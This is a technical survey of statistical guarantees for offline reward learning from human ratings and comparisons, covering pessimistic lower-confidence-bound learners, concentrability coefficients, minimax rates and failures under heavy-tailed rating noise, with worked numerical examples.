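# Statistical guarantees for penalised reward learning from offline human preference data

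## The learning problem, and what consistency, optimality and coverage mean

Reward learning from human feedback trains a decision-making system when nobody can write its goal down as a formula. People judge examples of behaviour, a statistical procedure fits a numerical reward to their judgements, and an optimiser searches for the behaviour that scores highest. In the offline form, the learner has a fixed data set of judgements and cannot ask further questions or try out actions. The best-known application is training chat assistants. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes the procedure behind OpenAI's InstructGPT: existing models produce several responses to each prompt, a person ranks the responses, a reward model learns from the rankings, and reinforcement learning then tunes the language model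 using that reward model.

Theorists study how good the final behaviour is after n judgements. A reward estimate can be accurate on most of the data and still lead to poor behaviour, because the optimiser looks for the highest estimate, which often contains a large error. Much of the theory is therefore about pessimism, which means subtracting an allowance for uncertainty from each estimated reward before choosing. Whether pessimism works depends on the noise in the judgements and on which actions the data contain.

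### The contextual bandit and its data

Most of the results concern the contextual bandit, a decision problem in which actions have no later consequences. A situation s is drawn from a distribution ρ, the learner takes an action a, and the action has a true reward r(s, a) between 0 and some maximum R. For a language model, s is the prompt and a is the whole response. If there is only one possible situation, the problem becomes a multi-armed bandit, and its actions are called "arms". This simpler problem is enough for many of the counterexamples in this literature.

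A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each situation. The best policy, π\*, picks an action with the highest true reward in every situation. The learner sees neither r nor π\*. It has n records, and in the standard set-up each record contains a situation and an action drawn, independently of the other records, from a sampling distribution d(s, a) that the learner did not choose. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) makes a weaker assumption, under which whoever collects the data may pick actions adaptively, even adversarially, as long as the feedback on each action comes from the true problem.

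Human feedback comes in two forms. The first is a rating, a number that a person gives to a single action on an absolute scale. If ratings equal the true reward plus noise with mean zero, their average estimates r(s, a) directly. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the rating models in common use also include a personal bias for each action, which can make the problem unsolvable. Suppose two actions have true rewards 1 and 0.8, and the annotator overrates the worse one by 0.5. The average ratings then approach 1 and 1.3, so collecting more data will not correct the order.

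A comparison is a person's choice of the better of two actions in the same situation. In the usual noise model, named after Bradley and Terry, the odds of preferring one action to the other are the exponential of the difference in their rewards. If the difference is 1, the person prefers the better action 73% of the time, and if it is 5, 99.3% of the time. Comparisons give information only about differences, so adding a constant to every reward in a situation changes neither the answers nor which action is best. The size of a difference affects only how often people contradict one another, so the scale of the estimated reward depends entirely on the assumed form of the noise.

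From such data the penalised learner proceeds in three steps.

1. It computes an estimate r̂(s, a) of each reward.
2. It subtracts a penalty b(s, a) that is large where the data are thin. With ratings, a typical penalty is a constant divided by the square root of the number of times the action occurs.
3. In each situation it chooses the action with the highest penalised estimate.

A learner that uses no penalty is called greedy. When the data are comparisons, each answer involves two actions, so the errors for different actions are linked and a separate margin for each action no longer fits well. The penalised learner instead collects all reward functions that agree with the data up to some margin and picks the policy whose worst value across them is highest.

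### Suboptimality and consistency

The suboptimality of a policy is the average true reward that it gives up against the best policy:

SubOpt(π) = average over s ~ ρ of [ r(s, π\*(s)) − r(s, π(s)) ].

The learned policy depends on a random data set, so its suboptimality is also random. Some theorems bound the average suboptimality over data sets, and others give a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. A bound of the second kind implies one of the first kind, because if the suboptimality is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ and never exceeds R, its average is at most ε + δR.

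An estimate is consistent if it converges to its target as n grows. This literature applies the word to reward estimates, to learning procedures and to the learning problem itself. A learning procedure is consistent if its suboptimality goes to zero as n grows. Ji and colleagues call policy learning consistent under their rating model because the action with the highest true reward also has the highest average rating, so unlimited data on every action would identify it. A learner may find the best policy from a reward estimate that is wrong everywhere, provided the estimate puts the actions in the right order. For example, squaring rewards between 0 and 1 changes every value except 0 and 1, but the best action stays the same.

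The opposite case causes more trouble, and it depends on how one measures the error of the estimate. Zhu and colleagues show that, for a linear reward, the maximum likelihood estimate (the reward parameters under which the observed answers are most probable) converges when the measure is the root mean squared error in the estimated reward difference, taken over the pairs that people compared. This measure weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. If a pair occurs once in 10,000 comparisons, an error of 10 on that pair adds only 0.01 to the mean squared error. But an optimiser will still choose a response from that pair if the error makes its reward look highest. In the same setting, Zhu and colleagues state that there are instances on which the greedy policy loses at least 0.1 on average for every n above 1.

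### Coverage and the concentrability coefficient

No method can learn about an action on which the data are silent, unless some assumption ties its reward to those of other actions. Full coverage means that d(s, a) is positive for every action in every situation. Single-policy coverage requires it only for the actions that the best policy would take, in the situations that can occur. Either condition is a yes-or-no matter, and yes may still mean one record in a billion. The concentrability coefficient measures the degree. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, define it as the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a situation–action pair and how often the data do. For a contextual bandit this is

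C\* = largest value over s of ρ(s) / d(s, π\*(s)).

The coefficient is never below 1, because both sets of frequencies sum to 1. It equals 1 when the data come from an expert who follows the best policy. With a single situation, it equals one divided by the probability of the best action in the data.

In an example with one situation and two actions, A is better than B. If 90% of the data show A, C\* = 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If only 10% show A, C\* = 10. The table adds two more mixtures. Its last column gives the older, stricter coefficient, which takes the largest ratio over all policies, including the one that always plays B.

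| Share of A in the data | C\* | Expected records of A among 1,000 | Coefficient over all policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.11 | 900 | 10 |
| 50% | 2 | 500 | 2 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 100 |

As the third column shows, dividing the sample size by C\* gives the number of records that bear on the best action, and the error for that action depends on this number. The first row shows why theorists moved from requiring coverage of all policies to requiring coverage of one. If 90% of the records show the best action, the data look excellent for finding it, yet the stricter all-policy coefficient is as bad as when only 10% do.

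With several situations, C\* is the largest of their ratios. Suppose two situations are equally likely, and the data contain the best action of the first with probability 0.45 and that of the second with probability 0.05. The ratios are 1.11 and 10, so C\* is 10, even though the data cover the first situation well. Ji and colleagues take the maximum only over pairs that the data can contain. This gives the same value under single-policy coverage, which they assume separately. Without that assumption, their formula would skip an uncovered best action instead of returning infinity.

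*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) uses a related measure, the largest ratio of an action's probability under the target policy to its probability under the policy that collected the data. If the collecting policy must be chosen without knowing the target, the smallest ratio that can be guaranteed is the number of actions, and choosing actions uniformly at random achieves it. Ordinary sampling from a language model gives every possible response a positive probability, so full coverage formally holds, but the ratio for a particular long response can still be extremely large.

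Rashidinejad and colleagues note that if the data miss the best policy in a multi-armed bandit, their penalised learner still competes with any action that the data cover, and the coefficient of that action takes the place of C\*. The guarantee does not extend to better actions outside the data.

### Where the loss comes from

A short piece of algebra organises nearly all of the proofs. Write q(s, a) for the score that the learner maximises, which is r̂ for the greedy learner and r̂ − b for the penalised one. Write π̂ for the policy it ends up with, and shorten r(s, π(s)) to r(s, π). Adding and subtracting the scores of both policies gives, in every situation,

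r(s, π\*) − r(s, π̂) = [ r(s, π\*) − q(s, π\*) ] + [ q(s, π\*) − q(s, π̂) ] + [ q(s, π̂) − r(s, π̂) ].

The first bracket is the estimation error at the best policy. The middle bracket compares two scores and is never positive, because π̂ is chosen to have the highest score. The last bracket is the overestimation at the chosen policy. Averaging over situations gives the suboptimality. Jin and colleagues prove this decomposition for problems with many steps, and the bandit is the one-step case.

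For example, suppose action A has true reward 1 and an estimate of 0.9 from a hundred ratings, while action B has true reward 0.5 and an estimate of 1.2 from a single rating. The greedy learner chooses B because its estimate is higher, and loses 0.5 in true reward. This loss is the sum of 0.1 from the estimation error at the best policy (choosing A), −0.3 from the difference between the two estimates, and 0.7 from the overestimation of B.

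An unbiased estimate has an average error of zero at the best policy, because the best policy does not depend on the data. The same would be true at the chosen policy if the learner picked it before looking at the data. But the learner picks it because of the estimates, so the lucky rating that inflates the estimate of B also causes the learner to choose B. Jin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation and illustrate it with actions whose true rewards are all zero. With a hundred such actions, one rating each and noise of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate is about 2.5 on average, although every estimate is unbiased.

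The mistake in that illustration causes no loss, since all the actions are equally good. A loss requires a worse action whose error can exceed the gap in reward. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives perhaps the smallest example. Two actions have true rewards 1 and 0, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and all but one of the N ratings concern the good action. The average for the good action falls below 1 half of the time, and the single rating of the poor action reaches 1 at least 15% of the time. These events are independent, so the greedy learner picks the poor action with probability at least 0.075 for every N from 2 upwards. The coefficient C\* is close to 1 throughout, so the data are nearly as good as possible by that measure.

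Pessimism removes the overestimation, and the proof takes a few lines. Suppose the penalty is valid, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ the inequality |r̂(s, a) − r(s, a)| ≤ b(s, a) holds for all situations and actions at once. Then the score r̂ − b lies at or below the true reward everywhere. In particular it does so at the chosen policy, however that policy came about, and the overestimation bracket cannot be positive. The dependence between choice and error no longer matters, because the bound holds wherever the choice may fall. At the best policy the true reward exceeds the score by at most the error plus the penalty, hence by at most 2b. Altogether,

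SubOpt(π̂) ≤ 2 × average over s ~ ρ of b(s, π\*(s)).

In the numerical example, penalties of 0.2 for A and 1.5 for B are valid. The scores become 0.7 and −0.3, so the learner chooses A. An action with no record also needs a valid score, and 0 is valid because rewards cannot be negative.

The bound requires overestimation to be controlled at every action, but it depends on the penalty's width only at the actions the best policy takes. This is why single-policy coverage can suffice. For multi-armed bandits with ratings and light-tailed noise, Rashidinejad and colleagues proved a bound of roughly √(C\*/n). If the best action is rare in the data, however, its penalty is wide, and the learner may settle for a mediocre action that appears more often. The argument also assumes that the penalty is valid, and much of what can go wrong with penalised learners is a failure of that assumption.

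### Two meanings of "converges"

In the example with a single poor rating, the share of ratings that go to the poor action shrinks as 1/N, so the way the data are collected changes with the sample size. If the share is instead fixed at 1%, the failure disappears as N grows. At N = 10,000 the poor action has about a hundred ratings, their average has a standard deviation of 0.1, and an average of 1 would be an error of ten standard deviations.

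"Converges" can mean two things. Under fixed-problem convergence, the problem is chosen first, and the suboptimality goes to zero as the sample size n grows. A uniform guarantee bounds the loss at sample size n for every problem in a class, including problems constructed after n is known. Rashidinejad and colleagues use the uniform notion, defining a learner's risk as its largest expected loss over all bandits with a given limit on C\*.

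When ratings are unbiased, even the greedy learner, which uses no penalty, eventually finds the best policy on a fixed problem with finitely many situations and actions, a fixed sampling distribution and single-policy coverage. Every action that can appear in the data collects more and more ratings, so by the law of large numbers its average rating approaches its true reward. This holds under any noise with a finite mean. Actions that can't appear in the data keep a score of 0 and cannot beat the best action. A penalty adds a bound that holds at a definite sample size for every problem in the class.

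Most failure theorems in this field rule out a uniform guarantee but not convergence on a fixed problem. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any loss below 0.3 and any N of at least 500, there is a bandit problem with C\* at most 1.1 on which the greedy learner loses at least that much on average. The problem is chosen after N, so it can differ between sample sizes. Other theorems are easier to misread as being about one fixed problem. Ji and colleagues state that a penalised learner suffers a constant loss on a contextual bandit at every sufficiently large n, but the bandit in their proof has n² actions and so grows with the data. Learning can also fail on a fixed problem, as it does when the annotator's bias reverses the order of two actions, and usually does when the best action never occurs in the data.

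Uniform results matter in practice because anyone with a real data set has one value of n, and a guarantee about the limit does not tell them whether they are near it. Chen and colleagues make this criticism of older reinforcement learning theory, which held the size of the problem fixed while the data grew and so had little to offer when the problem is much larger than the data set. Jiang and Xie give an example from problems with many steps. One standard estimator of a policy's value is unbiased and converges, but its error bound contains the coverage ratio raised to the power of the number of steps. With a ratio of 2 and 50 steps, that factor is about 10¹⁵. A prompt collection in which most responses occur once is more like the bandit with n² actions than a small table that fills up. A uniform failure theorem is best read as showing that no sample size is safe for the whole class, which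 is a much weaker claim than that more data would not help.

### Light and heavy tails

A valid penalty must cover the largest error among all the actions. The size of that error depends on the tails of the noise, meaning the probabilities of errors many standard deviations from the mean. Noise is light-tailed, or sub-Gaussian, if large errors are no more likely than under some Gaussian distribution. Here, noise is heavy-tailed if large errors are more likely than under any Gaussian, even if its variance is finite. Many probabilists use the term more narrowly, for tails that fall more slowly than an exponential.

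As an example, Ji and colleagues take a Gaussian error ε with standard deviation σ and replace it with ε|ε|, which squares its size and keeps its sign. The new error has mean zero and variance 3σ⁴, and the probability that it lies at least five of its standard deviations from zero is about 0.3%. For Gaussian noise with the same variance, the probability is about 0.00006%. Among 1,000 actions with one rating each, one should expect about three such errors under the heavier-tailed noise and practically none under the Gaussian.

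The two cases have the same variance, so a learner that uses only the variance will set the same penalty for both. This hardly matters for an action with many ratings, because averages of noise with finite variance become approximately Gaussian. The problem arises for actions with only one or a few ratings.

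## Directly observed rewards with light-tailed noise

When the noise is light-tailed, one formula gives a margin wide enough for every action at once, including actions with a single record. In this baseline case, the learner observes the true reward plus noise, without any shift or distortion from an annotator. The noise ε is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, meaning that the expected value of exp(λε) is at most exp(λ²σ²/2) for every number λ. Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ satisfies this, and so does the noise in any observed reward that stays between 0 and 1, with σ = 1/2. The average of m independent observations therefore misses the true reward by t or more with probability at most 2 exp(−mt²/(2σ²)).

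### The LCB algorithm and its proof

The lower confidence bound (LCB) algorithm turns this inequality into a penalty. Suppose there are S situations and A actions, the data contain m(s, a) records of action a in situation s, and the learner accepts a failure probability δ. The algorithm is then the penalised learner of the previous section, with the average observed reward of each pair as its estimate r̂(s, a) and with the penalty

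b(s, a) = σ √( 2 log(2SA/δ) / m(s, a) ).

Rashidinejad and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, and give a pair with no records an estimate of 0 and a penalty of 1. For a single situation, their penalty is the formula above with σ = 1/2. For several situations, they put a constant of 2,000 under the root. This makes the proof easier, but the penalty exceeds the reward's whole range until an action has thousands of records.

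The first of the proof's three steps shows that the penalty is valid. Setting t equal to b(s, a) in the tail inequality gives a failure probability of at most δ/(SA) for each pair (s, a). There are SA pairs, so the probability that any of them fails is at most δ.

The second step applies the decomposition from the previous section. If the penalty is valid everywhere, the suboptimality is at most twice the average penalty on the best policy's actions.

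The third step bounds that penalty by counting records. With one situation, the data contain n/C\* records of the best action on average, and at least half that many with probability at least 1 − exp(−n/(8C\*)). Inserting this count gives

SubOpt(π̂) ≤ 4σ √( C\* log(2A/δ) / n ),

with probability at least 1 − 2δ, provided n is at least 8C\* log(1/δ). With several situations, the best action in situation s has at least nρ(s)/C\* records on average. Its penalty is then of order √(C\*/(nρ(s))), and weighting by ρ(s) and summing gives at most √(SC\*/n), up to constants and logarithms. Some situations may have no record of their best action at all. These are mostly rare situations, and together they add a loss of order C\*S/n.

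The first step treats the counts m(s, a) as fixed, which is valid when the records are independent draws. If the collector reacts to earlier rewards, as Jin and colleagues allow, the counts depend on those rewards. For example, a collector who drops an action after one bad result leaves an average that is too low. The argument can be repaired by requiring the margin to hold for every possible count from 1 to n, which puts an extra factor of n inside the logarithm.

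### A worked example

Suppose there is one situation and 10,000 records. A good action has a true mean reward of 0.7 and appears in 9,900 of the records. Each of 100 poor actions has a true mean reward of 0.5 and appears in one record. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.2.

The average for the good action has a standard deviation of only 0.002. The largest of the 100 errors is again about 2.5 standard deviations on average, so the luckiest poor action appears to be worth 0.5 + 2.5 × 0.2 = 1.0. The greedy learner picks a poor action if any poor action's single observation exceeds roughly 0.7, and each one does so with probability 16%. The chance that none does is about 3 in 100 million, so the greedy learner loses 0.2 practically every time, even though 99% of the data are observations of the best action.

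With δ = 0.05 and 101 actions, the LCB penalty is 0.815 for one record and 0.008 for 9,900.

| Action | Records | True mean | Estimate | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good action | 9,900 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.008 | 0.692 |
| Luckiest poor action | 1 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.815 | 0.185 |
| Typical poor action | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.815 | −0.315 |

A poor action now wins only if its single observation exceeds 1.5, an error of five standard deviations. This happens in about one data set in 40,000. The proof allows for failure in one data set in 20, so it is very conservative here. The proof also makes no use of the fact that the poor actions are worse by 0.2, which gives the learner extra room for error.

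### The greedy learner's constant loss

Rashidinejad and colleagues use the same pattern to prove that the greedy learner can lose a constant amount at any sample size n of at least 500. A similar failure occurs with pairwise comparisons. In their construction, the best action has probability 1/1.1 in the data, and n³ − 1 poor actions split the remaining probability equally. For example, the best action could always give a reward of 0.8, while every other action gives 0.84 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 0.42.

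At n = 500 there are 125 million actions. About 45 records fall on poor actions, almost certainly each on a different one. Each has an even chance of showing 0.84, which beats the best action. Even with only 20 such records, the chance that all of them show 0 is about one in a million, so the greedy learner nearly always loses 0.38.

The LCB algorithm handles this problem easily. With δ = 1/n, the penalty for a single record is about 3.6, so no poor action scores close to the best one, which scores about 0.63. The theorem's guarantee is much weaker than the algorithm's actual performance. At n = 500 the bound is 0.47, which is worse than the greedy learner's actual loss, and it falls below 0.38 only at about 850 records. The bound is loose because it depends on the logarithm of the number of actions. Chen and colleagues remark that the method's efficiency adapts to C\* rather than to the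 number of actions. This is correct up to that logarithm, which is not negligible when the actions vastly outnumber the records.

### One margin for all actions

The proof requires the penalty to cover the errors of all actions at once, which is a stronger requirement than covering each action's error separately. Suppose the learner in the worked example gave each action an ordinary one-sided 95% confidence bound, subtracting 1.645 standard deviations. Each bound on its own would be correct 95% of the time. But the penalty for a single record would be only 0.33, and a poor action would win whenever one of the 100 observations exceeded about 1.03, which happens in about 35% of data sets. Five of the 100 separate bounds are expected to be wrong, and the learner tends to choose actions with wrong bounds because it picks the highest score.

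The learner cannot widen the penalties of only the poor actions, because it cannot identify them. Under light-tailed noise, however, the penalty grows slowly as it covers more actions, with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Going from 101 actions to a million raises the single-record penalty in the example from 0.815 to about 1.18. This growth rate comes from the Gaussian-like tail, and the same penalty can fail on human ratings with heavier-tailed noise.

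Jin and colleagues call any penalty that meets this requirement an uncertainty quantifier, whatever its formula. Their theorem for such penalties covers problems with many steps and assumes nothing about coverage, but poor coverage makes the bound looser. If the best action never appears in the data, its penalty is as large as the whole range of the reward, and the bound holds but is uninformative.

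### How much of the loss is unavoidable

For one situation and C\* of at least 2, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee a loss smaller than √(C\*/n) on every problem, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Their argument uses a common action with mean reward 1/2 and a rare action, making up 1/C\* of the data, whose mean is slightly above or slightly below 1/2. The learner has about n/C\* records of the rare action, so the average reward in those records fluctuates by an amount of order √(C\*/n). If the rare action's mean differs from 1/2 by that amount, no learner can reliably tell the two cases apart, and every learner loses about that much in at least one of them.

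When C\* is below 2, the best action makes up more than half of the data, and a learner who knows this can copy the most frequent action, with an expected loss that falls exponentially in n. If the best action has an 80% share, the bound on this loss is about 2 in 10 billion after 100 records, whereas √(C\*/n) is 0.11. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that if the LCB algorithm's penalty is large enough to achieve the exponential rate at C\* = 1.5, the algorithm misses the √(1/n) rate at C\* = 6.

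Copying the majority can fail when there are several situations. Suppose the first of two situations occurs 40% of the time and C\* = 1.5. Then 26.7% of records can show the best action in the first situation, 33.3% a wrong action in the first situation, and 40% the best action in the second. Copying the majority would then give the wrong action in the first situation, even with more data.

The LCB algorithm has the opposite fortune. With at least two situations it achieves a loss of order

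√( S(C\* − 1)/n ) + S/n,

up to logarithms, and no learner can do better for any C\* ≥ 1. The cruder calculation above had C\* where this bound has C\* − 1, and the improvement is large when the data come from a near-expert. With 100 situations, 10,000 records and C\* = 1.1, the square-root term drops from 0.105 to 0.032, leaving out constants and logarithms.

This is because the counts alone often determine the choice. Where the best action is more than ten times as frequent as all the others together, its penalty is much smaller than theirs, so the algorithm picks it with high probability even if the rewards are close. Only the remaining situations contribute the slow square-root loss. In each of them, the wrong actions together appear at least a tenth as often as the best action. The best actions account for at least 1/C\* of all records, so the wrong ones account for at most 1 − 1/C\*.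 The remaining situations therefore have a total probability of at most 10(C\* − 1).

### What optimality says about pessimism

All of these optimality results are minimax, meaning that they compare learners by their worst loss over a class of problems, so which learners are optimal depends on the class. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) fixes the number of records of each action and places no limit on C\*. It studies algorithms that compute an index for each action from that action's data alone and choose the action with the highest index. A wide range of these algorithms, including pessimistic, greedy and even optimistic ones, are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, so the minimax criterion cannot distinguish between them.

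We can see why by changing the worked example so that the good action has a single rival, with one record and a true mean of 1.0. The greedy learner picks this better action 93% of the time. The LCB algorithm, with its penalty recomputed for two actions, picks it about 8% of the time and otherwise loses 0.3. Limiting C\* excludes this problem, because a best action with one record in about 10,000 corresponds to a coefficient near 10,000. Pessimism therefore performs better in the comparison because the class contains only problems in which the data cover the best action reasonably well. This assumption is often sensible when competent people or models produced the data, but we cannot confirm it from the data.

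Jin and colleagues prove that their penalised method is minimax optimal, up to factors of the dimension and the number of steps, for problems whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. They describe the learned policy as the "best effort" that the data permit. I read this as a claim about the worst case, since another policy can do better on a particular data set, as the greedy policy does in the example with the rare good action.

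### When the data cover every action

A penalty becomes unnecessary when every action has enough records. The greedy learner, which uses no penalty, overestimates its chosen action by at most the largest error among all actions, so its loss is at most twice that error. If each action has probability at least p in every situation that matters, the loss is of order √(1/(np)), up to logarithms, and 1/p replaces C\*. If all actions in a situation have equal counts, the LCB algorithm subtracts the same number from each and makes the same choice as the greedy learner.

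In the worked example, 25 records for each poor action would be enough. Each average would then have a standard deviation of 0.04, so the greedy learner would choose a given poor action only if its average were off by about five standard deviations. The learner would fail in roughly one data set in 35,000. In the construction with n³ actions, every action has positive probability, but 1/p is about 11n³, so there are too few records to cover all the actions however large n is.

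Jiang and Xie describe a version of this for choosing among whole policies. The learner multiplies each observed reward by the candidate policy's probability of the action taken, divided by the collecting policy's probability of that action. The average of these weighted rewards is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's value. If no ratio exceeds C for any of K candidates, all K estimates are accurate to order R√(C log(K/δ)/n) for large n, where R is the maximum reward. The learner can then pick the highest estimate without a penalty. Operators of contextual bandits often add a little randomness to live systems' choices to keep these ratios bounded.

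To reach a loss of ε, a learner that samples every state-action pair equally often needs on the order of SA/ε² records, while the penalised learner needs on the order of SC\*/ε². With 1,000 actions and C\* = 2, these rates differ by a factor of 500.

### What is now settled

For contextual bandits with finitely many situations and actions, Rashidinejad and colleagues already established the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors. Later progress concerns problems in which actions affect future situations. In these problems, theorists multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, which gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. The 2021 upper bound on the number of records needed was proportional to SC\*/((1 − γ)⁵ε²), while the lower bound grew only with the third power of the horizon. With γ = 0.99, the two differ by a factor of 10,000.

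Chen and colleagues report that Li and colleagues closed this gap in 2024 with matching upper and lower bounds of order SC\*/((1 − γ)³ε²), up to logarithmic factors. The improved algorithm bases its penalty on the estimated variance and uses the full data set in every round, whereas the earlier method split the data into batches. The bound holds at every accuracy level, while many earlier results became optimal only above a very large sample size. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, also treats the finite case as settled.

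Chen and colleagues add that a smaller coefficient is often enough. They cap each of the best policy's frequencies at 1/S before comparing it with the corresponding frequency in the data. Suppose there are 100 situations with two actions each, the data cover all 200 pairs equally, and one situation occurs 90% of the time. Then C\* is 180, but the capped coefficient is 2, so using it in place of C\* reduces SC\* from 18,000 to 200. The smaller figure is right here because each best action has 1/200 of the records.

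Two qualifications matter for reward learning. First, the settled rate contains C\*, but for near-expert data a faster rate containing C\* − 1 is possible. Rashidinejad and colleagues conjectured that the penalised learner attains this faster rate in multi-step problems too, but proved it only for bandits and for a small three-step example. Second, Chen and colleagues assume in their multi-step analysis that the learner knows the reward function exactly and has to estimate only how situations follow one another. They expect unknown rewards to add only moderate difficulty, which is plausible when the learner observes rewards directly with light-tailed noise.

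## Human ratings with heavy-tailed noise

When people score answers, some of their errors may be far larger than Gaussian noise would produce. Ji and colleagues prove that such errors can make the LCB algorithm fail if its penalty depends on the noise only through the variance. They conclude that the learner must be given the shape of the noise distribution, which they consider unrealistic for human ratings. The theorem is correct, apart from some repairable errors in the proof, but the conclusion is too strong. A learner given only a bound on the variance can still succeed if it averages the ratings differently and avoids actions with few ratings. If the rating scale has a lowest and a highest score, the learner does not need the variance bound either.

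### The rating model

Ji and colleagues want to replace Janowski and Pinson's 2015 model, in which a rating is the sum of the true reward, Gaussian noise and a fixed bias Δ(s, a) for each action. This bias can reverse the order of two actions however many ratings the learner has.

In the new model, a rating is h(r(s, a), ε), where h is a fixed function unknown to the learner and ε is Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The mean rating of an action with true reward r is h̄(r), the average of h(r, ε) over ε. The function h must satisfy three conditions.

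1. The mean rating h̄(r) is strictly increasing in r, starts at h̄(0) = 0 and stays between 0 and R.
2. For each r, the rating is a polynomial of degree q in ε, and its noise is symmetric about the mean.
3. Neither h̄ nor its inverse stretches differences too much. For some constants C₁ and C₂ and all r₁ ≥ r₂, h̄⁻¹(r₁) − h̄⁻¹(r₂) ≤ C₁ h̄⁻¹(r₁ − r₂) and h̄(r₁) − h̄(r₂) ≤ C₂ h̄(r₁ − r₂).

The first condition guarantees that the best action also has the highest mean rating. Ji and colleagues' main example is h(r, ε) = r² + r²ε|ε|, for true rewards r between 0 and 1. An annotator who rates this way marks mediocre answers down more than excellent ones, and their ratings vary more for good answers than for bad ones.

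The new model is less general than the old additive model in one respect. In the new model, an action affects its rating only through its true reward, so two equally good answers must have the same mean rating. This rules out an annotator who favours long answers, whom the additive model can describe.

No polynomial of degree 2 satisfies the second condition, because a polynomial of even degree goes to the same infinity on both sides and so cannot give symmetric noise. The case q = 2 therefore uses ε|ε|, which is not a polynomial. Ji and colleagues answer that their theory covers any noise whose tail a polynomial of degree q dominates. That is the right requirement for a positive result, but a failure result needs tails at least as heavy as the polynomial's. The noise ε|ε| meets both requirements, because its absolute value is exactly ε².

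The example does not satisfy the third condition, although Ji and colleagues state that it does. For true rewards of 1 and 0.99, the mean ratings differ by 0.0199, while h̄(0.01) is 0.0001. The ratio is 199, and it grows without limit as the rewards approach each other. This does not affect the failure theorem, where the rewards differ by a fixed amount, but it matters for how fast the loss shrinks when the annotator distorts the scale.

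Other recent work keeps the noise simple. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026), which uses one model for ratings and comparisons, treats differences in evaluators' bias and accuracy as noise. Such models can fit human data well, but pooling evaluators makes large errors more common than they would be under a Gaussian with the same standard deviation. Suppose errors are Gaussian within each of two groups, with standard deviation 1 for the careful people who give 90% of ratings and 5 for the careless people who give the other 10%. The pooled standard deviation is 1.84. An error of at least five pooled standard deviations has a probability of about 0.65%, roughly 10,000 times the Gaussian figure.

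### Tails of Gaussian polynomials

The degree q determines how quickly large errors become rare. The power εᑫ exceeds a large number t when ε exceeds the q-th root of t, and for a Gaussian ε with σ = 1 the probability of this is roughly exp(−t^(2/q)/2). A lemma that Ji and colleagues take from Latała (2006) extends this to every polynomial f of degree q in a Gaussian variable. The probability that f(ε) lies at least t from its mean is bounded above and below by expressions of the form

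c × exp( −( t² / (c′ × variance) )^(1/q) ),

with different constants c and c′ in the two bounds.

With both constants set to 1, an error of ten standard deviations has probability exp(−100) for q = 1, about 0.00005 for q = 2 and about 0.01 for q = 3. All these distributions have finite moments of every order, so they are heavy-tailed only in the broad sense.

### The failure theorem

The algorithm in the theorem is LCB with the penalty

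b = c_b √( Ṽ² log(SA/δ) / m ),

where m is the number of ratings of the action and c_b is a constant. The learner has a figure Ṽ² that matches, up to a constant factor, an upper bound V² on the variance of ratings at every reward level. It replaces negative scores by 0.

Ji and colleagues prove that for every q ≥ 2 and every large enough n, there is a bandit with C\* = 2 on which this algorithm loses a fixed fraction of the maximum reward on average. How large n must be depends on q, δ, σ, R and the constants in the penalty. The bandit has good coverage, and *Is Offline Decision Making Possible with Only Few Samples?* (2024) states that LCB is minimax optimal for C\* ≥ 2 when the noise is light-tailed.

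The bandit in the proof has one situation and n² actions. The best action has probability 1/2 in the data, and the other n² − 1 actions share the remaining half equally. These other actions all have the same true reward, which is lower than the best action's by a fixed fraction of R.

About n/2 records fall on poor actions, usually with no two on the same action. Ji and colleagues give a lower bound of 1/e, or 0.37, on the probability that no poor action has more than one record. The actual probability is about 0.88, because when n/2 records are scattered over n² actions, the expected number of pairs that share an action is only about one eighth. The gap is large enough that the bound still holds despite a small sign error in the last sum of the proof.

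Next, consider one poor action with one rating. It wins if the error in that rating exceeds the penalty plus the difference in mean ratings. The penalty is proportional to the square root of log(n²/δ), and the difference in means does not grow with n. By the lower bound on the tail, the probability of such an error is at least a constant times

exp( −K (log(n²/δ))^(1/q) ),

where K depends on the constants but not on n.

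With at least n/10 such ratings, the learner avoids every poor action only if none of these errors occurs. For q ≥ 2, the exponent grows more slowly than log n, so the probability shrinks more slowly than any power of 1/n. The expected number of misleading ratings then grows without limit, whatever the value of K. Ji and colleagues replace the expression with a power of 1/n before taking the limit, so they must treat q = 2 separately and choose suitable constants. Keeping the original expression avoids both steps.

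For q = 1, the same expression is a power of δ/n² with exponent K. K increases with c_b, and once K exceeds 1/2, the expected number of misleading ratings goes to zero. A large enough constant in the penalty therefore solves the problem for Gaussian noise, but no constant does for q ≥ 2.

### How many ratings mislead

With n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and all constants set to 1, the bandit has 100 million actions and L = log(n²/δ) is about 21.4. The penalty for a single rating is √L, or 4.6 standard deviations. If we ignore the difference in mean ratings, an error exceeds this penalty with probability near exp(−L^(1/q)). About 5,000 poor actions have a rating.

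| Degree q | Chance that one rating beats the penalty | Expected number among 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Gaussian) | exp(−L) ≈ 0.0000000005 | 0.0000025 |
| 2 | exp(−√L) ≈ 0.0098 | 49 |
| 3 | exp(−L^(1/3)) ≈ 0.062 | 311 |

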